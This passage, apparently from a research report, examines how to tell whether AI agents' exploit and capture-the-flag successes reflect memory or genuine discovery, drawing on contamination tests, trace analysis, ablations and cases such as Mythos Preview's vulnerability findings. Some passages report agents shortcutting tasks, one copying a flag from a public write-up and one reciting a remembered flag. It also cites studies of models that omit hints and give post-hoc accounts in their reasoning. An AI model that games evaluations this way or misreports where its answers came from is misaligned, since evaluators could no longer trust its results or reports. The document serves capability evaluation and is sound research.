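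They were not fully independent, because 12 attempts involved each flaw. Copyparty, a file server, shows how much one product can matter. Agents succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts when its name was hidden and in all 12 when it was visible, which accounts for 10 of the 47 additional successes. Without Copyparty, the results are

- hidden: 49 of 228, or 21.5%
- visible: 86 of 228, or 37.7%

The gain falls from 19.6 points to 16.2, which is still large. The researchers' choice of the 20 flaws is also unlikely to explain it. Agents had done better on these flaws than on the whole benchmark, where they succeeded in 14.6% of attempts. If luck had helped them, they should have done worse in a second round, but they did much better.

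This is the best evidence in these studies that recognising a target can substantially raise a measured success rate. It is less clear how much of the gain came from remembering the flaws. Yang and colleagues found that the agent explicitly used prior knowledge in 31.3% of the 240 attempts with visible names (about 75), and knowledge about vulnerabilities in particular in 24.2% (about 58). In the roughly 17 other attempts that used prior knowledge, the agent apparently used only knowledge of the product, such as how its pages or programming interface worked.

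Success on Copyparty seems to come partly from knowledge of the product. In one successful attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled a feature of Copyparty's API before it found the flaw. An expert who had used Copyparty for years would have the same advantage, even against a flaw that nobody had reported.

The failures also suggest that knowing the product helps. On the full benchmark with names hidden, the most common cause of failure, at 35%, was an inability to work out which actions the application should forbid. With names visible, this caused only 5% of failures. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a model familiar with a product would know its rules better.

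These counts of prior knowledge can miss knowledge that an agent used without mentioning it, and can include memories that didn't help. On Gitea, a platform for hosting code, the model Kimi K2.6 recalled several old CVE IDs and spent the whole run investigating flaws unrelated to the target. Such false leads probably explain some of the 17 attempts that changed from success to failure.

Combining this method with the cutoff comparison would separate the two kinds of knowledge better. If a flaw became public after a model's cutoff, seeing the product's name cannot help the model recall that flaw. Any gain from restoring the name would then come from knowledge of the product or its older flaws.

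AnonVul has no results for the newest models. The strongest of the six agents in the main test used Claude Opus 4.8. In an additional test on ten difficult flaws, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts.

### Canary strings and invented observations

Some earlier methods looked for more obvious traces of memory. A canary string is a unique random string that a benchmark's builders put in its files. AI companies can use the string to find those files and exclude them from training. If a model can still complete the string, its training data almost certainly included a document containing it.

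A model that cannot complete the canary string may still have been trained on the solutions. Most write-ups don't include the canary, and many are older than the benchmark. NYU CTF Bench came out in 2024, for example, so a canary added then could not have marked a write-up from 2017. A company that removed every document with the string would still leave such write-ups in its training data.

The developers of EnIGMA, one of the agents in the live competitions, looked for signs that it remembered solutions. According to Benkraouda and colleagues, the developers searched for runs in which the agent submitted a flag in a single step or without any analysis, and also tested it on challenges from after the cutoff. Benkraouda and colleagues object that the first check catches only blatant cases and that the second compares challenges that may not be equally hard.

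The EnIGMA paper also reports that a model sometimes invented an "observation", the output of a command, instead of running the command and reading the real output. The paper calls this soliloquizing. It could be a sign of contamination, because the model may be reproducing a write-up that contained both the commands and their results. But language models also make things up for many other reasons, so an invented observation is good evidence of memory only if it includes a detail the model had not yet found and could not have guessed, such as the correct flag.

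A quick success does not prove memory either. In the kernel experiment, the agent succeeded with the first PoC it tried six times in the stronger setting, and three of those successes were on flaws from after the cutoff.

### Which conclusions each method supports

| Method | If the test finds an effect | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flaws before and after the cutoff | Memory of the older flaws may have helped, if both groups are equally hard | The average benefit of such memory is probably below some limit, which is loose when there are few recent flaws |
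| Use fresh challenges | The old score does not predict performance on these new challenges | The agent does about as well without published solutions |
| Ask for the answer without the task | The model has almost certainly seen that answer, if the match is exact | The model did not recite the answer, but may remember the method |
| Change the name or wording | The agent relied on those cues, if the drop is larger than in an unchanged rerun | Those cues were not necessary, but the agent may have recognised the program |
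| Restore the product's name | Knowledge connected with the name helped | The name added little, but the agent may have recognised the product without it |
| Ask for a canary string | The training data included a document with the string | Almost nothing |

The strongest evidence that a model remembers a challenge is that it can state the exact flag without solving it, but this applies only to that one challenge. Memory is least likely to explain a success when the agent had no internet access and exploited a flaw that was not public when training ended. If the dates are right, the agent could not have remembered an advisory or write-up for that flaw, though it may have remembered a very similar flaw in another product.

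Supplying agents with known exploits can show roughly how much perfect memory of them would help. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, agents succeeded in 7.5% of 495 attempts without a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and 22.8% with one. To succeed, an agent had to go slightly beyond the public exploit, such as by reading data from a location chosen at random for that run. If the models had remembered the PoCs perfectly, they should have done about as well without them. They evidently did not remember most of the PoCs well enough to use them, though they may have remembered some, or parts of many.

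None of these methods can prove that memory is absent. A statistical test can only put an upper limit on its effect, and a recall test covers only the questions researchers thought to ask. Disguising a program removes the clues they noticed, but *AgentXploit* warns that remembered code patterns or attack strategies may still help after its developers strip out names, comments and file paths. Researchers also could not remove all of this knowledge, because a model that had never learned how login checks fail would be a poor attacker.

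## Tracing a single success to its source

Tests on many targets can show how much memory or a knowledge base helps on average, but not how any one break-in happened. For example, the agent got into 60 of 100 copies of the booking application with an exploit library and 15 without it. Those totals don't show whether the library contributed to the break-in on copy 37, which the agent might have managed anyway. To find out, somebody has to read the record of that run.

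Most CTF benchmarks check only whether the submitted flag is correct. An agent can get a correct flag by exploiting the target, but also by finding it in an unprotected file, copying it from a write-up or remembering it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents CTF-Abacus, a method that sorts recovered flags by the evidence of where each one came from.

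### The order of events in a run

CTF-Abacus works from the trace, the log of what the agent did and what came back. Milner and colleagues write a run of *n* steps as

*T* = (*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ is an action, such as a command, and *o*ᵢ is the observation that follows it. Every model ran in D-CIPHER, a framework in which a planner assigns tasks to other agents, so the method first merges all the agents' logs into one sequence. A language model then labels each step with its penetration-test stage and technique.

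Next, the method looks for three events:

- ξ, the first step that genuinely exploits the target
- *f*, the flag's first appearance, along with its source (the target, somewhere external or the model's reasoning)
- *s*, the first submission of a flag

Ordinary software can find *f* and *s* in the log. Finding ξ takes judgement because the method has no reference solution to compare the run with. A language model therefore decides which step, if any, was a real exploit. Milner and colleagues used two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to guard against a judge favouring its own company's models.

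A flag counts as a genuine solve if it came from the target and ξ happened before *f*. Suppose testers hide a flag in the librarian's account on a practice copy of the booking application, and an agent leaves this trace:

| Step | Action | Observation | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the login page | The page gives the version as 2.3 | |
| 2 | Try an ordinary wrong password | The server refuses it | |
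| 3 | Send a login request that uses the faulty check | The server opens a session as the librarian | First exploit, ξ = 3 |
| 4 | Open the librarian's notes | The notes contain the flag | First appearance, *f* = 4 |
| 5 | Submit the flag | The flag is correct | Submission, *s* = 5 |

Step 3 comes before step 4, so this is a genuine solve. If a developer had left the flag in a comment on the login page, *f* would be 1 with no exploit before it, and the verdict would be "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from an online write-up would count as "looked-up". If the flag had first appeared in the model's reasoning, a person would decide whether the model had derived it, recalled it, guessed it or got it from a leak in the test.

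### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues applied the method to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. After setting aside 47 runs they could not evaluate, they had 1,056 recovered flags. Some of the counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Exposed on the target, with no exploit shown | 151 | 14.3% |
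| Derived in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags backed by an executed exploit ranged from 62% to 87%, depending on the benchmark. It was lowest on Cybench, where agents also recovered the fewest flags, so flags from a harder benchmark aren't necessarily more likely to come from an exploit. Knowing which challenge an agent solved isn't enough either, because 40% of the 196 challenges with at least one recovered flag had some flags that were backed by an executed exploit and others that weren't.

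Counting only executed exploits lowered the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because 27% of all the flags had no executed exploit behind them, so the relative drop would average about 27%. The models' ranking also changed, though that is less surprising when all six lose similar amounts.

A flag found without an executed exploit was not necessarily memorised. More than half of the 286 such flags were exposed on the target. Of the 127 that first appeared in the model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had derived 115 and recalled only 9. For example, a cryptography challenge may supply everything needed to decode a message, and a strong model can sometimes solve it without running any code.

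One of the runs with no exploit is a clear case of recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several times to download the program it was supposed to examine, but couldn't reach the server. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the right flag. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to reach its target, so it took the flag from a write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded both runs as successes.

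Security researchers checked the verdicts by judging 92 cases without seeing CTF-Abacus's decisions. They agreed with 93.5% of its "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. The sample is small, especially for the second figure, and the researchers note that on trivial challenges even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

Searching for keywords in the command that first produced the flag is simpler and would need far fewer resources, but it was nearly useless when tested. It marked 29.0% of the flags without an executed exploit as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those with one. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector catches with how often its detections are correct, was 0.28 out of 1. The same command can be a shortcut in one run and part of a careful analysis in another. For instance, listing the readable text in a program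 may reveal an exposed flag or only a useful clue.

### A remembered exploit passes as genuine

CTF-Abacus traces the source of the flag, but not of the idea behind the exploit. In the library trace, the agent might have worked out step 3 on its own, adapted a PoC from its knowledge base or remembered the developer's advisory. The verdict and the values of ξ, *f* and *s* are the same in all three cases. The 770 genuine solves therefore show that the agents could carry out those attacks, but an unknown number may have relied on remembered write-ups. The 9 recalled flags can't be used to estimate that number, because they include only cases where the model recited the flag itself.

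Generating a new flag for each test prevents a model from memorising the flag, but not the technique for reaching it. *Mako* (2026), which describes an agent for attacking web applications, uses a new random flag every time the software builds a challenge, and searches the raw output of the agent's tools for it. *ExploitGym* also generates new flags, but adds a check in which another agent reads the whole run and can reject a success that reproduced a known public exploit. This check addresses the right problem, but the judging agent may not recognise an exploit that is obscure or has been substantially rewritten by the attacker.

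Another possible clue is whether the agent understood what it was attacking. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages and used a language model to judge the stages that require understanding. The judge had to quote a specific step as evidence and could not see whether the run had succeeded. On the picoCTF challenges, it found that agents had recognised the program's main algorithm in 77% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones. On the harder NYU challenges, it found this in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones.

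The picoCTF result could be explained by agents sometimes remembering the solution and skipping the analysis. It could also be that many of the challenges were easy enough to solve without much analysis, as Benkraouda and colleagues suggest. The judge was also somewhat strict. In a sample of runs, it disagreed with a human expert on 7 of 60 decisions, and in 6 of those the expert saw understanding that the judge had missed. A run with little visible analysis is worth a closer look, but an expert who knows this kind of flaw well would also show little analysis.

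### Removing the entry and running the attack again

Supplied knowledge is easier to trace than remembered knowledge because the framework can log it. Cruiser, described by Peng and colleagues, looks things up with two tools, one that lists the files in its knowledge base and one that opens a file, so every lookup is a step in the trace. AutoPentest searches automatically before each action and adds the closest passages to the prompt. A log of the model's tool calls would not include those passages, so testers need to save the full prompt as well.

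Investigators already use agents' logs in a similar way. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows how to reconstruct what an agent called OpenClaw knew at the time of an incident. OpenClaw's session log records the files it read and changed, but not changes that a person made directly to its memory files. Milner and colleagues propose tracking retrieved material for CTF-Abacus, but leave this to future work.

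A log can show that the agent saw the PoC before it broke in, but not that it needed the PoC. To test that, an experimenter can remove the entry and run the attack again. If *K* is the knowledge base and *k* is one entry in it, the effect of that entry on this target is

*S*(*K*) − *S*(*K* without *k*),

where *S* is the success rate over repeated runs. Testing all *n* entries would require *n* + 1 sets of runs, but only the entries that reached the model are worth testing. Since the agents in Peng and colleagues' logs rarely searched at all, that would often be a short list.

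In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this on a large scale with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted one document that the agent had read, replayed the run from that point and compared the outcomes, for a total of 23,322 observations. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named the governor but not the party looked useless by itself, yet the agent needed the name for its next search. An attacking agent might similarly depend on a knowledge base entry that identifies the software but contains no exploit.

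By the measure used in *Bridge Evidence*, removing the document made the outcome worse in about 37% of cases, and most of those documents would not have helped a model answer the question directly. But the average answer was very slightly better after a deletion. Many of the individual effects may therefore have been noise, since any change to the prompt can change what an agent does next. *Bridge Evidence* reduces this noise by turning off random sampling, but reruns with nothing deleted would have measured how much remained.

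Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose making such a control standard. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so checking only for success would have missed the errors.

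Attacks also need repeated runs, because some that succeed once fail when repeated under the same conditions, as in the kernel experiment described earlier. A single failure after the PoC is removed is therefore weak evidence that the PoC mattered. Nine successes in ten runs with the PoC and one in ten without it would be far stronger evidence.

The result is harder to interpret when removing an entry has no effect. The knowledge base might hold both a PoC and a detailed advisory for the booking application, either of which is enough for the attack to succeed. *MemCredit* (2026), which applies paired replays to the memories of web-browsing agents, notes that removing either of two entries with the same necessary fact may have no effect. It therefore tests an entry alongside different selections of the others. For the knowledge base, that would include a run with neither the PoC nor the advisory.

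The model may also have the same information in its weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with passages from that set and from another they had not been trained on. They tested whether four methods of scoring a passage's influence could tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out attacks, but the difficulty is the same. If an agent still breaks in after an experimenter removes the PoC, it may have worked out the attack or remembered it. Remembering is much less likely if the flaw was disclosed after the model's training cutoff.

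Published ablations of attacking agents, such as those by Peng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, removed whole knowledge bases. Removing a single exploit to see whether it explains a particular break-in appears to have been proposed but not yet tried.

### Changing the target

Testers can also change the target instead of the agent's knowledge. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that turns one challenge into 24 versions by renaming parts of the program, inserting irrelevant code or disguising the program more thoroughly. They tested 13 model configurations on versions of 16 challenges. Renaming made little difference, and the average score was at least 88% with any single kind of insertion. The average fell to 64% when the tool combined four kinds and to 28% when it used a program designed to make code unreadable.

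The disguised programs were also harder to read, so those drops don't measure memory. More importantly, Honarvar and colleagues deliberately kept the same exploit strategy in every version. An agent that succeeds on all 24 versions is not just recognising names, but it could still be using a remembered strategy.

To detect a remembered or stored exploit, the tester should change the target so that the exploit no longer works but a similar attack does. For the booking application, that could mean moving the flaw to a different part of the login check. An agent that understands the flaw should adapt, while one that can only repeat the PoC should fail. A different kernel test described earlier came close to this by requiring agents to go slightly beyond the public exploits. Still, adapting shows only that an agent can go beyond the old exploit, not that it would have thought of the attack without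 that exploit.

### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can look for the exploit there. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this possible for OLMo, a family of open models. The system searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in a few seconds. It finds every stretch of the model's output that appears word for word in the data, then keeps the rarest. It estimates how rare a stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so long passages with unusual words come first. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch it kept.

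In the library's case, the strongest evidence might be a match on the name of the dummy account in the researcher's PoC. If the agent used that name in its attack, and the name appeared neither on the target nor in anything the agent had retrieved, the likely source would be the PoC in the training data. A match on a standard login command would be very weak evidence. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of what the model wrote.

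Failing to find a match is also weak evidence that an exploit is new. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for functions that models had reproduced with the same behaviour but different code. To rule out functions that any competent model would write, they compared each model with an earlier or related version that had not had the same training on that code. Depending on the model and dataset, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions passed this test. Comparing the text would have missed more than 90% of the functions they flagged by running the code. Exploits are also code, so a model might rewrite a known one in the same way.

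Newer search tools handle differences in wording better. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) finds similar phrases as well as exact ones, and its developers have used it to look for test questions in training data. None of these tools helps with models whose training data is secret, including the leading commercial models. Using them to trace an exploit from an actual attack run is also still a proposal.

### The model's own account

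Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may reveal the source of an idea. Experiments with hints give some indication of how reliably it does. Researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 98% and 5%. These figures come from a keyword search and are approximate, but the gaps are large. A reviewer who reads only an agent's closing summary could easily miss a source that the agent had named in its reasoning.

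The full reasoning can be incomplete or misleading too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justify an answer after the fact without mentioning the bias behind it, even when the prompt contains no trick. An agent could likewise remember an exploit and then write a plausible account of discovering it. The 115 derived flags therefore warrant some caution, since a model that remembered a flag might still write out a valid derivation.

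But a model that doesn't mention a source isn't necessarily hiding one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. In *Lie to Me*, two ways of classifying the models' reasoning gave overall faithfulness rates of 70% and 83%.

A statement such as "this is the known flaw in version 2.3" is therefore useful evidence that the model recognised something, although it may have the wrong flaw in mind. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it recognised nothing. DeepSeek's remark that its challenge was "well-known" is convincing mainly because the rest of the trace shows that the agent never obtained the program, so it had nothing from which to derive the flag.

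## When known steps in a new combination count as a discovery

Suppose an agent broke into the library's booking application, and the trace rules out that it looked up the attack or recited it from memory. Every step it took appears somewhere in the published literature, but nobody had combined those steps before. Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the attack is a discovery or a recombination. They would first have to settle whom the attack was new to and which part of it was new.

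### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about creativity in people and machines, distinguished ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She called the first kind P-creative (for psychological) and the second H-creative (for historical). If a pupil works out a proof of Pythagoras' theorem without having seen one, the proof is P-creative, even though the theorem was first proved more than 2,000 years ago.

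For an attacking agent, the distinction leads to four questions:

- Was the idea missing from the material supplied during the run? A complete log can settle this.
- Was it missing from the training data? For most models, outsiders have to infer the answer from dates and behaviour.
- Was it missing from the public record? A thorough search of advisories, patches and papers can make this likely.
- Was it missing from everybody's knowledge? Nobody can establish this, because criminals and intelligence agencies keep some flaws to themselves.

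An idea can be new to the agent even if it is already public. Suppose the model's training ended in March, the developer announced the login flaw in May, and an agent with no web access or knowledge base finds the flaw in June. The agent has only rediscovered the flaw, and nobody will issue a CVE ID for it. But the June result is as good evidence of what the agent can do as the same result in April, before the announcement. The date matters much more to the library, which could have installed a patch by June.

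Conversely, if somebody put an unpublished exploit in the agent's knowledge base, an attack using it would look like a zero-day to everyone else, even though the agent had contributed almost nothing new.

Definitions of a zero-day differ on whose knowledge of the flaw counts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and used the term for flaws that the software's developers had not known about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, used it for bugs that nobody had known existed, which is a much stronger claim. The difference matters for the smart contract flaw that the agents found days before a real attacker exploited it, because the attacker may have known about it before the agents did.

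### Six grades of novelty

An attack that is new to the public can still consist almost entirely of known steps. The grades in this table are based on the cases discussed below, not on an established standard.

| What is new | In the library's case |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a known exploit rerun | The agent runs the PoC for version 2.3 on a server with version 2.3 |
| The fit: a known exploit adapted to a changed target | The library has customised its login page, and the agent rewrites the PoC to match |
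| The place: a known kind of flaw somewhere new | The agent finds the same mistake in a rival product, where nobody has reported it |
| The chain: known steps in a new arrangement | The agent joins two minor flaws, neither of which would get it into an account |
| The technique | The agent gets past a kind of login check that experts had thought sound |
| The class of attack | The agent shows that a component nobody had thought to attack is a weak point in many products |

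The grades do not measure difficulty or harm. A long chain of known steps can take more skill than a small improvement in technique, and rerunning a known exploit can do more damage than either.

A flaw and its exploit can also belong in different rows. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Some of these exploits may well have been new, even though the flaws were already known. Carlini and colleagues accept that the model might have remembered something about the flaws, but they doubt it because the exploits were about as sophisticated as those it wrote for unknown flaws. That is a reasonable argument about the model's general skill,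 but it doesn't rule out memory playing a part in any particular exploit.

### Familiar flaws in new places

The lowest two grades are rerun and adaptation. CTFSOLVER's stored attack on the Apache flaw was a rerun. The kernel test that required agents to go slightly beyond a public exploit was a test of adaptation.

Many reported AI discoveries fall into the next grade. In an early example, Google Project Zero (2024) used Big Sleep, an agent built by two Google teams, to examine the database engine SQLite. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. It then showed the agent a change, along with the developers' note on it, and asked whether related problems remained in the current code. This is called variant analysis, in which security researchers start from a mistake that developers have already fixed and look for others like it.

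Big Sleep, an agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable memory error in SQLite that nobody had reported. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. People had given the agent a past code change to start from. Google Project Zero chose this task partly because starting from a past mistake removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search. The flaw was only loosely related to that change, so the hint did not contain the answer, and 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, which bombards a program with altered inputs, failed to find it. Remembered knowledge also helped the agent, which often went straight to a suitable built-in feature of SQLite without first looking up what was available. Google Project Zero still thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would do at least as well. In July 2025 The Hacker News reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite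 flaw before attackers could exploit it.

By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues could give a model much less guidance. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, using a prompt of roughly one paragraph. Without any human intervention after that request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of the machine.

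A model that discovers a zero-day may still be drawing on its memory of a similar flaw. Carlini and colleagues argue that the discovery "must be genuine" because the model cannot have learned about the zero-day in training, but that rules out only memory of the flaw itself, provided nobody had ever described it in public. The FreeBSD flaw closely resembles an older one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a routine that checks messages in the RPCSEC_GSS protocol and copies part of each message into a buffer without making sure that it fits. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) describes the same kind of overflow in a function that validates RPCSEC_GSS messages in MIT Kerberos, a widely used authentication system.

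Judging by its age, the FreeBSD mistake was introduced about two years after the Kerberos flaw became public. Anyone who remembered the Kerberos flaw would have had good reason to check the same routine in other software. The resemblance does not show that Mythos Preview did this, because a model that read the file carefully could have noticed the mistake without remembering the Kerberos flaw.

The two records also show that a new CVE ID proves little about novelty. FreeBSD's flaw has its own ID because it is a separate mistake in a separate product and needs its own patch. Nobody had to show that the kind of mistake was new. The database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used holds more than 418,000 CVE records, while CWE has roughly a thousand entries for kinds of weakness, so there are hundreds of flaws per entry on average. The FreeBSD flaw is a stack-based buffer overflow, one of the oldest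 kinds. Carlini and colleagues call their exploit for it "rather standard", although the model had to spread it over six messages to make it fit. The new ID is evidence of a new instance, and the flaw would have received it whether or not the model used a new technique.

### Chains

A chain is harder to grade because each part may be of little use to an attacker alone. In OpenBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that consisted of two mistakes. The first was normally harmless, and the second was in code that normal traffic could never reach. The model found that the first mistake made that code reachable, which would let an attacker crash the machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues also report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine. Typically, one flaw reveals where something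 is in memory and another lets the attacker change it.

Publishing individual steps does not reveal which chains of them work. An attacker with 50 known steps can arrange them into about 5.5 million chains of four different steps (50 × 49 × 48 × 47), and nearly all of these are useless.

But finding a working chain does not always take insight. If each step plainly supplies what the next one needs, ordinary planning software like CHECKMATE's could find the chain even if nobody had used it before. US patent law applies a similar test. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious when it yields only predictable results. By that test, there is a good case for calling the OpenBSD attack a discovery, because no ordinary description of the harmless mistake would have listed "makes other code reachable" among its effects. The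 case is much weaker for an agent that runs a published login exploit and then downloads the membership list, even if it is the first to do those two things to this library.

Early in 2026, agents were poor at chaining flaws together. On one web challenge that required several flaws, Peng and colleagues found that only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain. The rest either missed a flaw or failed to combine the ones they had found. If 15 systems made two attempts each, as on the Apache challenge, that is 5 successes in 30. They conclude that an explicit memory structure helps, which makes sense, because an agent cannot combine a new clue with earlier findings it has not retained.

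Newer models do much better, although nobody appears to have repeated that challenge with them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those into complete attacks. A primitive is a single forbidden action, such as reading protected memory. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI, the UK institute that later built Zero Energy, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed all 10.

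The testers had designed the chain in Cooling Tower, so it could be new to the model but not to everyone. The Linux chains are better evidence of historical novelty because nobody had planted them. People helped with some of the most impressive examples, though. Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos Preview to extend one browser exploit until an attacker could gain access to the operating system's kernel just by getting someone to visit a web page.

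### New techniques

Some of the clearest examples of new techniques come from cryptography, where researchers publish the best known attack on each scheme and new attacks have to beat it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July 2026, both found with Mythos Preview.

One is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US standards competition and had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry in its mathematics would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether anybody could. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours of work. The expected computation needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical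 to attack.

Mythos Preview had access to published cryptographic papers and reviewed them extensively before it found the attack. The papers supplied a good deal of knowledge, but they did not contain the missing piece of the attack. Access to the literature therefore does not count against a discovery the way access to a matching proof-of-concept exploit would.

The other result is an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. It belongs to a long line of attacks that save time by storing intermediate results in a large table. Mythos Preview devised a way to search the table that removed the need for one guess among 256 possibilities. Each lookup took more work, but after further optimisation the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It remains purely theoretical because the attacker would need the encryptions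 of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

In the work that led to the AES result, the model at first made no serious attempt at the problem because it treated improvement as impossible. A researcher had to tell it several times that the goal was something new and worth publishing. Those messages might slightly lower a grade for the work's autonomy, but people contributed none of the cryptographic idea.

### Is there a new class?

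A new class of attack changes what people think can be attacked. The usual example of one discovered by humans is Spectre, disclosed in 2018, which exploited the way processors guess what a program will do next. Makers of chips, operating systems and browsers all had to respond. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June 2026, Mythos Preview's bug-hunting had produced nothing comparable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not uncovered entirely new classes of vulnerability.

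The best AI candidate for such a discovery is an attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic produced the attack with unreleased Claude models. The company shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026 and published two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, then assessed the attack.

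As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the novelty lies in how the cost of the attack grows. The lattices in question consist of *k* structured components, each of size *n*. Ignoring smaller factors, a quantum computer running the attack would need about

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

operations, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. To see why this matters, leave out *k* and take logarithms to base 2. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*^(log *n*) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. A cost of 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

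The standards instead get their security by keeping *n* at 256 and adding components, and *k* appears in the exponent. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Against the current standards, the new attack is much worse than the old ones, which are already hopeless. CIRG still expects improvements soon, but it is not yet known whether they will reduce the computation needed for a practical attack.

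"New technique" is the safer grade for this attack until other researchers have found out how far it extends. It could arguably be called a new class of attack, because it changes what people can assume about a whole family of problems. But it works by exploiting structure, and cryptographers already had reason to think that structured lattices might give attackers more openings than unstructured ones.

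### How people check that something is new

Showing that an attack works can be much quicker than showing that it is correct in theory, let alone new. The HAWK attack came with code that anyone could run. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, although Mythos Preview had found it in a week.

Checking novelty starts with a search for prior art. The model's own literature review is a weak check because the same blind spots could affect both the discovery and the search. Anthropic also consulted academics and, before publication, sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers, who are among the people most likely to recognise an old idea about it. CIRG went further with the lattice result, comparing the attack with the best known ones and distinguishing it from another recent series of attacks on structured lattices, which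 rely on a different AI-generated result.

For software, the corresponding check is to compare a finding with past reports and patches, then try it on the latest version. In CyberGym, such checks narrowed hundreds of crashes on patched programs to nine new flaws. The code's history can also show when a mistake was introduced. Carlini and colleagues traced a flaw in the video library FFmpeg to code from 2003, which became exploitable after a rewrite in 2010. Such dates show how long a flaw went unreported, but somebody may have known about it and kept quiet.

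Most of Mythos Preview's findings were still secret in April 2026 because developers had patched fewer than 1% of them. For some, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document. Once they release the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. This can establish priority over someone who reports the flaw later, but it can't show that nobody knew of it earlier.

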